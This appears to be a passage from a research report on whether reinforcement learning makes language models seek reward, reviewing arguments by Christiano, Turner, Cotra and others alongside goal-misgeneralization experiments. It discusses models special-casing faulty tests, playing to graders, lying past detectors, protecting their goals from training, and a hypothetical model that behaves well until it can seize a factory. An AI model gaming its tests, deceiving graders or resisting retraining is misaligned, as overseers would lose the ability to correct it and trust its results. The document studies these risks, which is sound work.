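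The test also depends on the model believing what the prompt says about the reviewers. A cautious model that suspects a trap will behave well in both conditions and look like a model with a norm. Researchers can check whether the model mentions suspecting a trap, or hide the test among ordinary tasks. But if earlier training included many staged temptations, the model has good reason to suspect one.

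## Does better fit give a goal an advantage in training?

The sixth step of the argument is that a model is more likely to learn to pursue a target that fits training better. But fit only measures how well a target predicts, in hindsight, which way the updates went, whereas training responds to how much reward a model earns by pursuing the target.

As an earlier section showed, a random logging fault lowers a target's fit without giving any model a reason to act differently. In the 1,000-episode example, this is true of the two logging faults among the 32 misses, and of any of the 30 test errors that the agent could not have anticipated.

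Pursuing the intended outcome can also earn less reward than seeking reward directly, even when that outcome fits every episode. Suppose an honest coding agent attempts 1,000 bugs. It fixes 900, and those patches pass their tests. It fails to fix the other 100, and those patches fail, so the intended outcome matches the recorded reward in all 1,000 episodes. But on 20 of the bugs it failed to fix, the agent could read the test file, which checked only a handful of inputs. A reward-seeker could have passed those tests by writing special cases for those inputs, and would have earned 20 more rewards on the same tasks. These missed rewards don't appear in the honest agent's record, because that agent never wrote the special cases.

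| Episode | Does the intended outcome fit? | Would a reward-seeker earn more? |
|---|---|---|
| Random logging fault reverses the reward | No | No |
| Wrong test rejects a correct patch, and the agent can see the mistake | No | Yes |
| Honest failure on a bug whose tests are easy to fool | Yes | Yes |

The pressure on the model comes only from discriminating episodes, and only from those where the different actions earn different rewards.

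### The case for selection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this pressure exists in comments on Turner's 2022 essay. Developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. We should therefore expect gradient descent to select reward-seeking policies over time. He thought the argument worked equally well for small fragments of a policy that compete within one network.

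Christiano conceded that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, that gradient descent doesn't find the best possible policy, and that no theorem guarantees the result. But he argued that if one model scores better than another on the quantity that training improves, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the better one, and that possible complications don't remove that reason. Turner had objected that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward that a model never has. Christiano replied that this would plausibly lead a model to learn "task completion" instead of "reward" only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

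If the recorded reward always matched the intended behavior, honest obedience would score as well as playing to the graders, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Cotra says it is unclear which would develop in that case, and guesses the training game without defending the guess. Even a few mismatches would favor the training game, because the best overall strategy would then be to play it and watch for more. In one of Cotra's examples, evaluators notice that a model has improved the daily efficiency of a company's supply chain, but not that the changes have made the chain more vulnerable to rare shortages.

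Cotra thinks it is dangerous to bet that gradient descent will be too crude to pick up such small advantages, because deep learning would have to be powerful enough to produce a world-changing model and yet weak in exactly the way that would suit us.

The claim that honesty can at best tie assumes a reward-seeker that predicts its rewards correctly. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models when reward-seeking should emerge, gives three conditions for this: the model is intelligent enough, it can infer how it will be scored, and long reasoning is not penalized. If any of these fails, honesty can earn more reward. Suppose a reward-seeker gains 1 on the 2% of episodes that are discriminating, but loses an average of $c$ on the other 98% because it wastes time studying the grader or misjudges what the grader rewards. Its net lead is $0.02 - 0.98c$, which disappears once $c$ exceeds about 0.02. A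 model that reasons clumsily about graders may therefore earn more by just doing the work. Christiano's argument allows for this, since it starts from a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world. As models improve, clumsiness offers less protection against reward-seeking.

### Two rules in competition

A small calculation gives an idea of how strong the selection could be. Let a policy follow one of two decision rules in each episode: "repair the bug" or "get the tests to pass". If $p$ is the probability of the second rule, its odds are $p/(1-p)$. In a simple model of training, the natural logarithm of these odds rises in each episode by an average of

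$$\alpha \, d \, g$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $d$ the share of episodes that are discriminating, and $g$ how much more reward the second rule earns on those. This has the same exponential form as the model that Shapira and colleagues used for flattery.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a share of 2% and a reward difference of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.0002 per episode. After 10,000 episodes they have risen by 2, which multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that began by following the second rule in 1% of episodes now follows it in about 7%.

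The previous section did not settle how much a model could learn from the eight errors per thousand that remained after the audit. If a model can anticipate all eight and they all favour the same rule, the share is 0.8%. The odds then grow only 2.2-fold in 10,000 episodes but about 3,000-fold in 100,000, so in this mathematical model a good audit slows the change but does not stop it.

But the model assumes that training compares the two rules however rarely the policy follows one of them. The basic update rule from the first section can strengthen only actions that the policy actually takes. For that rule, the average shift in log-odds is

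$$\alpha \, d \, g \, p\,(1-p)$$

At $p = 1\%$, this is about a hundredth of the earlier figure. After 10,000 episodes, the probability has risen only from 1% to about 1.02%. The second rule needs roughly 540,000 episodes to become as probable as the first, compared with 23,000 in the simpler model. If $p$ starts at zero, it stays there. If the policy would write a special case only once in a million opportunities, it has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of writing even one during the 200 discriminating episodes in a run of 10,000.

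Other algorithms give more weight to a rare success. Under GRPO, as in the earlier example, a single pass among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65. The order in which a model discovers strategies also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's final solution can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first.

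The protection from the $p(1-p)$ factor therefore depends on the kind of exploit. Any chatbot will sometimes phrase an answer a little more flatteringly than usual, so training soon compares the flattering version with the plain one. Hardly any coding agent will stumble on a way to alter its stored reward. Christiano did not think exploration was the real difficulty, because reward and task completion already differ on ordinary, intended behaviour. That is a good reason to expect training to select for pleasing the grader, but a weaker reason to expect it to select for tampering with the record.

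### How many coins have to move?

The calculation takes the share of discriminating episodes as given and represents the learner with two numbers. Experiments have measured how large that share must be for a real network, starting with the coin game from the beginning of this report.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level each time. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen, starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin at random after training, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

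Such an agent still picks up many coins, because they often lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A policy that ignored the coin would have got it in 55.5%. Even the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

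Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a growing share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. If a policy of running right also got 55.5% of the displaced coins in these levels, it would have missed fewer than half of them and lost less than 1% of the available reward, so even that small a loss was enough to change what the agent pursued.

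The position of the displaced coins may matter as much as their number. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level during training. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. Langosco and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a maze game, where their agent had learned to look for a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a small region around that corner, the agents kept using the location as a guide, and stopped only when the region was quite large. Perhaps an agent that heads for the corner comes across nearby cheese so often that it loses little reward.

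In another maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Pursuing the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. So even when two goals earn the same reward, a network may be more likely to learn one of them.

These results partly support Christiano's argument. A goal that earned slightly more reward displaced one that was apparently easier to learn, because a few levels distinguished between them. However, the goal that replaced it was getting the coin, an object on the screen. Getting the coin and getting the reward were the same event in all these levels. The experiments therefore show that a feature of the game can displace another that earns less reward, but they provide no evidence on whether reward itself can displace the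 coin as the goal.

### When revealing levels are rare

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares in that range in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and found that 2% is not always enough.

They define a *true goal* as what the reward measures and a *proxy goal* as another goal that a policy might pursue. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than $C$. The definitions treat the two goals differently because they concern whether a level can penalise a model for pursuing the proxy.

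Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a share $d$ of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most $d$ on average. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it can end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and $d$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can end with this one. The first theorem states this result and adds that the policy can lose more than $\beta C$ after training if a share $\beta$ of the levels it then encounters are C-distinguishing. For example, with $d = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.45 in use.

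The theorem establishes only that training could end with such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they don't model which of the acceptable policies a network would tend to learn. For that they ran experiments in three grid worlds, in each of which a mouse moves through a maze:

- In the first, it earns a reward for finding cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish.
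- In the third, it collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible is a good proxy goal.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse pursued the proxy in the corner and key games until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, it stopped doing so at about 1%. These figures and the 2% for CoinRun suggest that the threshold varies at least tenfold between simple games, and nobody should expect any of these figures to hold for a language model.

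The results also conflict with the two-rule calculation, in which ten times as many episodes make up for a tenth of the share. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for substantially longer in the dish game, the mouse became only slightly better at pursuing the cheese. So a small advantage in reward may fail to change a goal even over a long training run.

Their remedy is to make the revealing levels more common. It uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy on a level $\ell$:

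$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

Here $V$ is the average reward that a policy earns on that level. An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy does worst by this measure, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese somewhere else. By the second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result against such an adversary will also earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in use, on any mixture of the same levels. The policy can see which level it is on, so some policy has zero regret on every level. The best result against the adversary is therefore zero regret, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that result has at most $\varepsilon$ of regret on each level and on any mixture of them.

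Real adversaries are less thorough. In the corner game, all the adversarial methods led the mouse to pursue the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. When the researchers let the most flexible adversary calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate regret from the mouse's past scores, it did worse in the key game than ordinary training. Chests are so rare on that game's distinguishing levels that the mouse seldom got a high score there by chance, so the adversary's estimates of the possible score were misleading.

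Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is right on the distinguishing levels, but note that in practice it may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. In the calendar example, the adversary would compare recorded rewards, so an honest patch that fails a mistaken test would look like a case of high regret. The adversary would then present more tasks with mistaken tests, and training would push the agent towards exploiting them, because making distinguishing episodes more common helps whichever goal earns more recorded reward.

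### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

The games above each have one proxy goal and one kind of task. Language models train on many kinds, and *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to ask what difference that makes. It counts an attempt as reward-seeking if the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. For each kind of task, the average reward is

$$\bar{R} = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

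where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s$ the average reward on such attempts and $l$ the average reward on all others. The essay calls $s$ the reward-seeking skill and $l$ the local skill, because it assumes that the habits behind $l$ may be of little use on other tasks. The difference $s - l$ is the *skill gap*. In the two-rule example, a difference of 1 on 2% of episodes amounts to a skill gap of 0.02.

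In that example the gap stayed the same. Here both skills improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. Both can reach the same maximum. While reward-seeking is rare, nearly all the practice goes into the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. If it does, the gap closes and the pressure toward reward-seeking ends. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking wins in two situations: if it starts with a lead and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts level but improves fast enough to pull ahead.

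Adding more kinds of task increases the advantage of reward-seeking if what a model learns on one carries over to the others. A trick that works on only one task gains nothing from the rest. With the earlier figures and 20 kinds of task, 1,000 episodes each, training on each kind adds 0.2 to the log-odds of reward-seeking on that task. If nothing carries over, the odds grow 1.2-fold. If half of each gain carries over to every other task, the log-odds on each task rise by 0.2 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.1, and the odds grow about 8-fold.

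*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of kinds of task at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. This number is higher when reward-seeking is less likely at the start, and plotting the two on logarithmic scales gives nearly a straight line, which is the "scaling law" in the essay's title. So if making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start doubled the number of kinds of task needed, making it a hundred times rarer would roughly quadruple it. On this account, developers could not rule out reward-seeking by starting from a model that almost never thinks about reward, because a varied enough set of tasks would still make it dominate.

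The essay's simulations showed the same pattern with up to 10,000 kinds of task that differed in difficulty and in how much they had in common. The simulations were adjusted so that their results coincided at one point, so the slopes of the lines are meaningful but the absolute numbers are not. These results assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as the alternatives do. If either assumption is false, more variety need not favour reward-seeking.

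The second assumption is doubtful, because other skills carry over too. One reader commented on the essay that arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, which an outcome-seeker would also do. Another reader wanted the essay's model to include a disadvantage for reward-seeking. If thinking about the grader helps only an AI that already has the skill a task requires, more practice at the task may be more useful.

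A different simplification in the toy model works against reward-seeking. It assumes that getting better at a task doesn't improve an AI's performance when it reasons about reward, which *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic. A reward-seeking programmer can surely use what it has learned about programming, and once the toy model allows for this, reward-seeking wins more easily. Models of this kind also leave out reflection. Mallen, whose behavioral selection model is the essay's starting point, writes in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model's most important omission is how a system's own deliberation might change its motivations.

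No experiment has yet tested the scaling law. *Physics of RL* considers existing training runs hopeless for this purpose because too many things vary at once, so it proposes building small test cases. Researchers would take a language model and a set of tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, then use examples to make such reasoning common enough for a short run to reinforce. They would train on each task separately to see whether a larger advantage makes reward-seeking spread faster, and measure how much of it appears on tasks left out of training. Then they would train on several tasks together. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking will need a smaller head start as they combine more tasks.

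## Why might a goal that fits less well be learned anyway?

In the corner game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the mouse kept running to the corner even when a few per cent of the levels had the cheese somewhere else, although going for the cheese would have earned it more reward. So a network can learn a goal that fits its training less well than another goal does. Turner, Byrnes and others give reasons to expect something similar with the recorded reward, which could fit every episode and still not become a model's goal. Some of these reasons are weaker for language models than for the agents that first inspired them.

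### What an update strengthens

In Turner's example of the trash-collecting agent, each press of the button strengthens whatever the network was doing just before. The network was probably processing the room. A trash detector became active near the centre of its view and led to a grasping movement, and none of this concerned the button.

Suppose the agent later learns how the button works. It can correctly predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press again. But this is a reason to press only if the agent already wants to be changed in this way, and so far training has taught it to get trash into the can. Pressing the button would also make it care less about trash, so an agent that wants the trash put away has a reason to leave the button alone.

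The toy policy from the calendar example can show this in numbers. Let the probability of grabbing the trash depend on two internal signals:

$$p = \sigma(w_T h_T + w_R h_R + b)$$

Here $h_T$ is how active the trash detector is, and $h_R$ is how active a thought such as "this will be rewarded" is. The weights $w_T$ and $w_R$ set how strongly each signal promotes grabbing, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the agent grabs the trash and the software records a 1, the basic rule changes the two weights by

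$$\Delta w_T = \alpha(1-p)\,h_T \qquad \Delta w_R = \alpha(1-p)\,h_R$$

With $p = 0.20$, a learning rate of 0.5 and a fully active detector ($h_T = 1$), the first weight rises by 0.4. If the agent didn't think about reward, $h_R$ is zero and the second weight doesn't change. The recorded reward fits this episode, as it fits every other, but that fit doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward.

Even a faint thought of reward changes that. With $h_R = 0.1$, the second weight rises by 0.04, and it will rise again in every rewarded episode where the thought is present. So why wouldn't an agent think about reward early in training? Turner responded in 2022 by asking why an agent in a room with blue walls wouldn't start out thinking that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and have that thought strengthened instead.

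This is a good answer for a network that starts with random weights. A language model, however, is trained on text about graders, rewards and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Turner added a note in 2025 admitting that he had not understood this when he wrote the essay, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about these things. He still thinks only evidence can settle the matter.

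He had already softened the essay in other places. The original version claimed that an agent that doesn't think about reward before getting it will not become a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He now accepts that training could connect a prediction of reward to an action even if the two had never been connected before, but he considers this only one of several ways values might form. He also expects agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value. In 2023 he limited the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world to plan with.

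*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a contribution to the debate about Turner's essay, rejects even this limited version. A simple algorithm such as PPO can produce a network that has learned its own, more sophisticated learning procedure, which works out what earns reward in a new task and plans to get it. Cohen's imagined video-game player would need such a procedure. Conversely, an algorithm that plans can produce something that does not optimise reward. The result depends on the system, the tasks and the amount of training.

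### Was the point already known?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analysed what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, which they call "mesa-optimization". They distinguish the "base objective", the reward developers use to train a system, from the "behavioral objective", which an observer could reconstruct from what the system does. When Turner's essay appeared, members of the team replied that their paper already contained its basic point and had explicitly stated that nobody knew how to make an agent optimise a specified reward. Their account of deception also depended on the idea that updates strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. In that account, a model with its own aim behaves well because it understands its training, and training then strengthens the model, including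 its aim.

Turner objected to calling a reward function an "objective". He argued that it determines a series of updates and does not describe what is good from the agent's point of view, and that the word encourages people to assume the agent shares the objective. His critics saw this as a dispute about terminology, though one granted that the paper had not communicated the point well. After rereading an earlier essay on the same distinction, Turner accepted that at least some researchers had understood it before him.

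Both sides agree that selecting a model for high reward does not by itself make reward the model's goal. They also agree that an agent whose code makes it plan for reward is an exception. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent from theoretical work. Neither side claims to have shown that a language model cannot learn reward as its goal.

Turner later called the essay the most important one he wrote in 2022, but wished he had stated its lessons more plainly. He has become less attached to predicting which values will form inside a network. He now expects the most influential systems to be language models with tools, and doubts that the networks themselves will have strong goals.

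### A number the policy never receives

Even a model that has learned about reward does not usually receive its own reward as input. The software computes the reward after the model's last action and does not include it in the next episode's input. Turner argues that this affects what a network learns to represent. Suppose an agent earns reward by escaping mazes. Updates have to make "move right" more likely when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is in the way, so the network learns to detect exits and walls. Updates do not similarly require it to detect the contents of the memory location that stores its reward, because none of its choices depends on them.

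On this view, exits and coins are more likely to become goals than reward is, because the agent can see them while it decides. The reward doesn't exist yet at that point, even though it will fit the episode afterwards.

Some designs do give the network information about reward. Developers often let PPO's reward-predicting network share weights with the policy, so what that network learns about reward can influence the policy. (GRPO has no such network.) In the *Appendices*, Cotra imagines Alex predicting its final reward at every step, as an extra task that helps it connect its decisions to their results. Such a model would have an estimate of its reward whenever it makes a decision.

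A language model can also predict its reward without any such design. The calendar agent is told in its prompt that somebody will test the patch, and if the tests are in the sandbox, it can run them and read the verdict. That verdict fitted 998 of the 1,000 episodes in the earlier example, though the agent never sees the stored number. The objection is therefore much weaker against "make the tests pass" than against "raise the number in the record".

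Christiano doubts that people or machines find it harder to care about things they never observe. He notes that people want to have children, but many also want to leave a legacy they won't live to see. He also expects models to understand the idea of reward while still in training.

Another version of the objection is that reward has no meaning once training is over. Turner asked what the "reward" would be if a model copied itself to a distant server and the original laboratory then blew up. Christiano agreed that the idea is ambiguous in such cases, but thought it clear enough in ordinary use, where it means the score the model would get if developers selected the conversation for training. Since developers do train on samples of real use, a model could reasonably consider what that score would be.

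### Actions the model never tries

Theorems about reinforcement learning seem to promise that an agent will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. One method with such a guarantee, *value iteration*, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly recalculates each entry:

$$V(s) = \max_a\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ again sets how much weight later rewards get. A large reward anywhere therefore raises the value of every state from which the agent could reach it.

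Turner's example is a drug on the other side of the world. Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the drug gives a single reward of 100 after ten steps of travel with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at home forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and the journey is worth $100 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 35, so an agent that follows the table travels to the drug.

But this works only because the table already covers the whole world. An agent that learns from experience will not find out that the drug is worth 100 unless it tries the drug. The theorems for such agents assume that they try every action in every state again and again, and Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. So these theorems do not show that a real agent must end up pursuing its reward by every available means.

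This gives only limited protection. An agent that writes a special case for a faulty test once in a million attempts, on average, is more than 99.99% likely to do so at least once in ten million attempts, and large training runs contain a great many attempts. A language model can also work out an exploit on its first attempt, because its training data includes discussions of badly written tests. The small models that Wong's and Ward's teams trained found their loopholes in fairly short runs.

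Turner recognises that an agent might press the button by accident while exploring, and that the update would then make it more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. Developers can keep an agent away from a button or from the software that stores the reward, but not from its grader, because the grader scores everything the agent produces.

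### What the model learns first

The order in which a model learns things may also matter. Suppose a calendar agent spends its first ten thousand episodes on easy bugs and is too weak to fool the tests. During this time the intended outcome fits almost every episode, and the agent learns to choose edits according to whether the code will work. Later it discovers how the grading works and can predict its reward accurately, but it has no obvious reason to start choosing edits by that prediction. On this view, how well a goal fits while the model's goals are forming matters more than how well it fits over the whole run.

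Cotra's two objections to the childhood version of this argument also apply here. Steady reward for deception could gradually weaken the early goal, and a language model may have information about reward from the start. The *Appendices* add that simple habits are effective when training is narrow and the same solutions keep succeeding. In varied training with many tricky episodes, Cotra expects a model to do better by figuring out how to get the most reward than by relying on a habit such as "do something basically reasonable". This advantage grows with the number of tasks unlike any the model has encountered before.

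An early goal survives longer when this pressure is weaker, and the pressure can also disappear. Under GRPO, a prompt on which the early goal always succeeds doesn't weaken that goal. A prompt can weaken it only if a rival goal sometimes produces a better score on that prompt.

Some researchers conclude that developers should train values before skills, for instance by punishing deception severely while a model is still bad at deceiving. The timing is difficult. A model that has finished its text training can already distinguish obvious lies from subtle ones, so punishment may only train it to tell subtle lies. But if developers begin much earlier, the model writes gibberish, and they have nothing to judge.

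### Protecting a goal from training

Once a model has a goal, it may act to keep it. Byrnes considers an agent whose early successes all earned reward. It might come to want task completion, reward, or both to different degrees, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If the agent comes to want task completion, and by then is intelligent, aware of its situation and able to influence it, it can avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as a person might refuse a highly addictive drug.

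Turner gives a similar example with fruit. An agent has learned to look for raspberries, each of which earns a reward of 1. In a new task, there is a blueberry worth 100 at the end of a maze. The agent predicts that getting the blueberry would train it to look for blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze. Since training can't strengthen an action that the agent never takes, the blueberry's reward has no effect on the weights, however large it is.

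A critic replied that an agent that can predict its own updates can surely predict its reward too, and would go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so. Another participant answered that such agents choose using a learned estimate of each situation's value, which can differ from the reward. An agent that learned its estimate entirely from raspberries might turn down the blueberry. The exchange did not lead to an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

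A language model in ordinary training would find it harder to avoid an action than the agent would to stay out of the maze. Developers choose the prompts and the software picks actions partly at random, so the model would have to keep the probability of the action it is avoiding extremely low in every attempt. It would also need a settled goal and a good understanding of its training before the updates had changed that goal, so Byrnes's argument depends on the order in which the model learns these things.

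Byrnes adds that the best way to protect a goal depends on when updates happen. If they happen continually while the agent acts, it should avoid tempting experiences that could change its goal. If they happen only after each episode, the process is more like evolution. An animal that inherits a love of raspberries could do more to promote raspberry-eating by having many descendants who share the taste. Similarly, a model could score as highly as possible so that training keeps it and its goal. It would take every opportunity for reward that a reward-seeker would, so its behaviour in training would not reveal the difference.

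A model that protects its goal would not necessarily leave the button alone either. In a note in his essay, Turner credits his collaborator Quintin Pope with the point that such a model would probably still want to control the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the model's values.

### Which models can training reach?

Each update changes the weights only slightly. A model that pursues reward might earn more than the current one, but training might still not reach it if all the models in between earn less.

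Under the rewards in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector study, for example, a clumsy liar that is caught half the time earns an average of 0.5 per lie, against 1 for a true answer, so training pushes it back towards the truth. A skilled liar, caught one time in five, averages 1.4 per lie. If a model could become skilled only by first being clumsy, training might never produce a skilled liar.

In their experiments, this barrier often failed. The models' answers varied, some of the lies went undetected, and training reinforced those. There is no such barrier to flattery, because a slightly more flattering answer can earn slightly more reward than a neutral one. The barrier is more plausible for exploits that earn no reward until every part works, such as breaking into the machine that stores the rewards.

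Christiano questioned whether updates are as limited as Turner suggested. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, began with random weights and no notion of meaning, yet it learned something about the meaning of words. Christiano asked why training could not also lead a model to think about reward. Turner replied that text prediction is an easier case because each update points towards the correct next word, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the actions that the model happened to try. He also expects updates to build on what a network can already do. For example, an agent that already runs away from wolves can easily learn from a frightening encounter with a bear to run from large furry animals in general. But by the same reasoning, a language model may easily learn to seek reward, because it already has a concept of reward.

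Cotra thinks anyone who expects a powerful model not to play to its graders is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. The *Appendices* describe evidence that would support such a claim. Researchers would first show that a trained model can recognise the colour red. They would then predict that rewarding it for approaching red objects will teach it to approach purple ones instead, because purple is a more natural target for gradient descent. Cotra would be much less worried if many such predictions came true in different domains.

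The maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line does not pass this test, because both goals had earned it the same reward. The mouse that ran to the corner comes closer, since it lost reward by pursuing its goal. But it was a small network that had to learn about cheese and corners from scratch, and Cotra's test is about models that already have the ability in question. Cotra also recalls that there were once theoretical reasons to fear that gradient descent would get stuck on poor solutions to complicated problems, but that in practice it works well on many of them. This means that it finds models with a high reward, which need not be the models that developers hoped for.

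### Do these replies deny that fit matters?

Only Turner's argument about what an update strengthens denies outright that a target is more likely to be learned as a goal if it fits the training episodes better. If updates strengthen whatever was active when the model acted, a target gains nothing from fitting an episode unless the model was thinking about that target. But if a language model does think about reward, updates can strengthen those thoughts, especially on episodes where they lead to a better score. That leaves only Turner's claim that training never compares targets by how well they fit.

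According to three of the other replies, fit is not enough. The model must also be able to represent the goal when it decides what to do, the goal must displace whatever the model learned earlier, and small updates must be able to reach it. Someone could accept all three and still believe that better fit gives an advantage among goals that meet these conditions equally well.

Limited exploration and goal protection are fully compatible with fit being important, because they prevent some of the episodes that the recorded reward fits and the intended goal doesn't. If no agent ever writes the special case or enters the maze, those episodes can't count against the intended goal, so the recorded reward's advantage in fit is smaller or disappears.

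## What other goals fit every training episode?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that training always produces a model whose goal matches every episode. The intended outcome is then out of the running, because it missed 32 of the 1,000 episodes in the earlier example. But the recorded reward is not the only goal left. A model could come out of the same training with any of these:

- Repair the bug in every episode except 32 named ones, and leave it unrepaired in those.
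- Get the recorded reward until the end of 2030, and after that write the longest programs possible.
- Make as many calendars as possible over the next thousand years, and earn high rewards in training because the developers would otherwise change this goal.

The list of exceptions fits because it contains exactly the episodes in which the updates went against the intended outcome. The dated goal fits because all training took place before the end of 2030. The calendar-maker fits because it behaves in training just as a reward-seeker would.

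Models with these goals would behave very differently after training. A model whose goal is the list would keep repairing bugs honestly, because the list includes no new tasks. A model with the dated goal would exploit faulty tests until the end of 2030 and then start padding its code. A model with the goal of making calendars would do good work until it saw a safe chance to take over a factory.

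### Green and grue

Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's 1955 example about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a rival word, *grue*, whose definition depends on a future date, say the end of 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does.

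Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If those emeralds give us a reason to expect the next one to be green, they seem to give us an equally good reason to expect it to be grue. But a grue emerald that somebody first digs up in 2031 is blue. (No stone changes colour. The two predictions disagree only about stones that nobody has examined yet.)

The dated goal works the same way, with episodes in place of emeralds. "Matches the recorded reward" corresponds to green, and "matches the recorded reward until the end of 2030, or the length of the program after that" corresponds to grue. Developers can add thousands more episodes before the date without learning which goal the model has, because each episode fits both goals. They can tell the model that it is 2031 and watch what it does, but this tests only one date, and only if the model treats that date as real.

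Whether a word's definition needs a date depends on the words you start with, so the date in grue's definition is not a good reason to dismiss it. Goodman showed this with a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and examined before the end of 2030, or green and not examined by then. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define "green", because a green thing is grue if somebody examines it before the end of 2030 and bleen otherwise.

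Goodman concluded that we can't use logic to choose between "green" and "grue", so he looked at how people have used the words instead. People have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", an advantage he called *entrenchment*.

### What perfect fit costs

We can also compare goals by how much it takes to write them down. In the 1,000-episode example, the hypothesis that the updates follow the intended outcome needed 204 bits to treat its 32 misses as noise. A list of exceptions removes the misses, but the list itself takes up space. Naming one episode out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 32 names take about 319. The order of the names doesn't matter, which saves about 118 bits, and no name appears twice, which saves about one more:

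$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{32} \approx 200 \text{ bits}$$

The two figures are close because both measure the information needed to identify the 32 episodes that went the other way. You can make a goal fit every episode by listing its failures as exceptions, but this makes the goal about as hard to believe as admitting the failures would.

Descriptions of exceptions can be shorter when the exceptions follow a pattern. Suppose the 30 test errors are exactly the episodes that involve dates after 2100. The phrase "dates after 2100" has 16 characters, or 128 bits in ordinary computer text. The two logging faults must still be listed, which takes another 19 bits, so the total is 147 bits instead of 200.

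If hundreds of tasks each have different flaws in their tests, a goal with a separate exception for each would be long. One general rule would be shorter: fix the bug, except where the tests would reward something else. But to apply this rule to a new task, an AI has to work out what was probably tested, so it needs a model of the grader. It would then make nearly the same choices as an AI whose goal was to pass the tests. This supports part of the case for reward-seeking, because the shortest ways to make the intended outcome fit every episode require predicting the grader.

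The dated goal is much shorter than the list. A code could give each of 100,000 concepts a 17-bit name and each day of the next century a 16-bit name. Connecting words such as "until" would add no bits, and neither would the planning that the calendar-maker needs.

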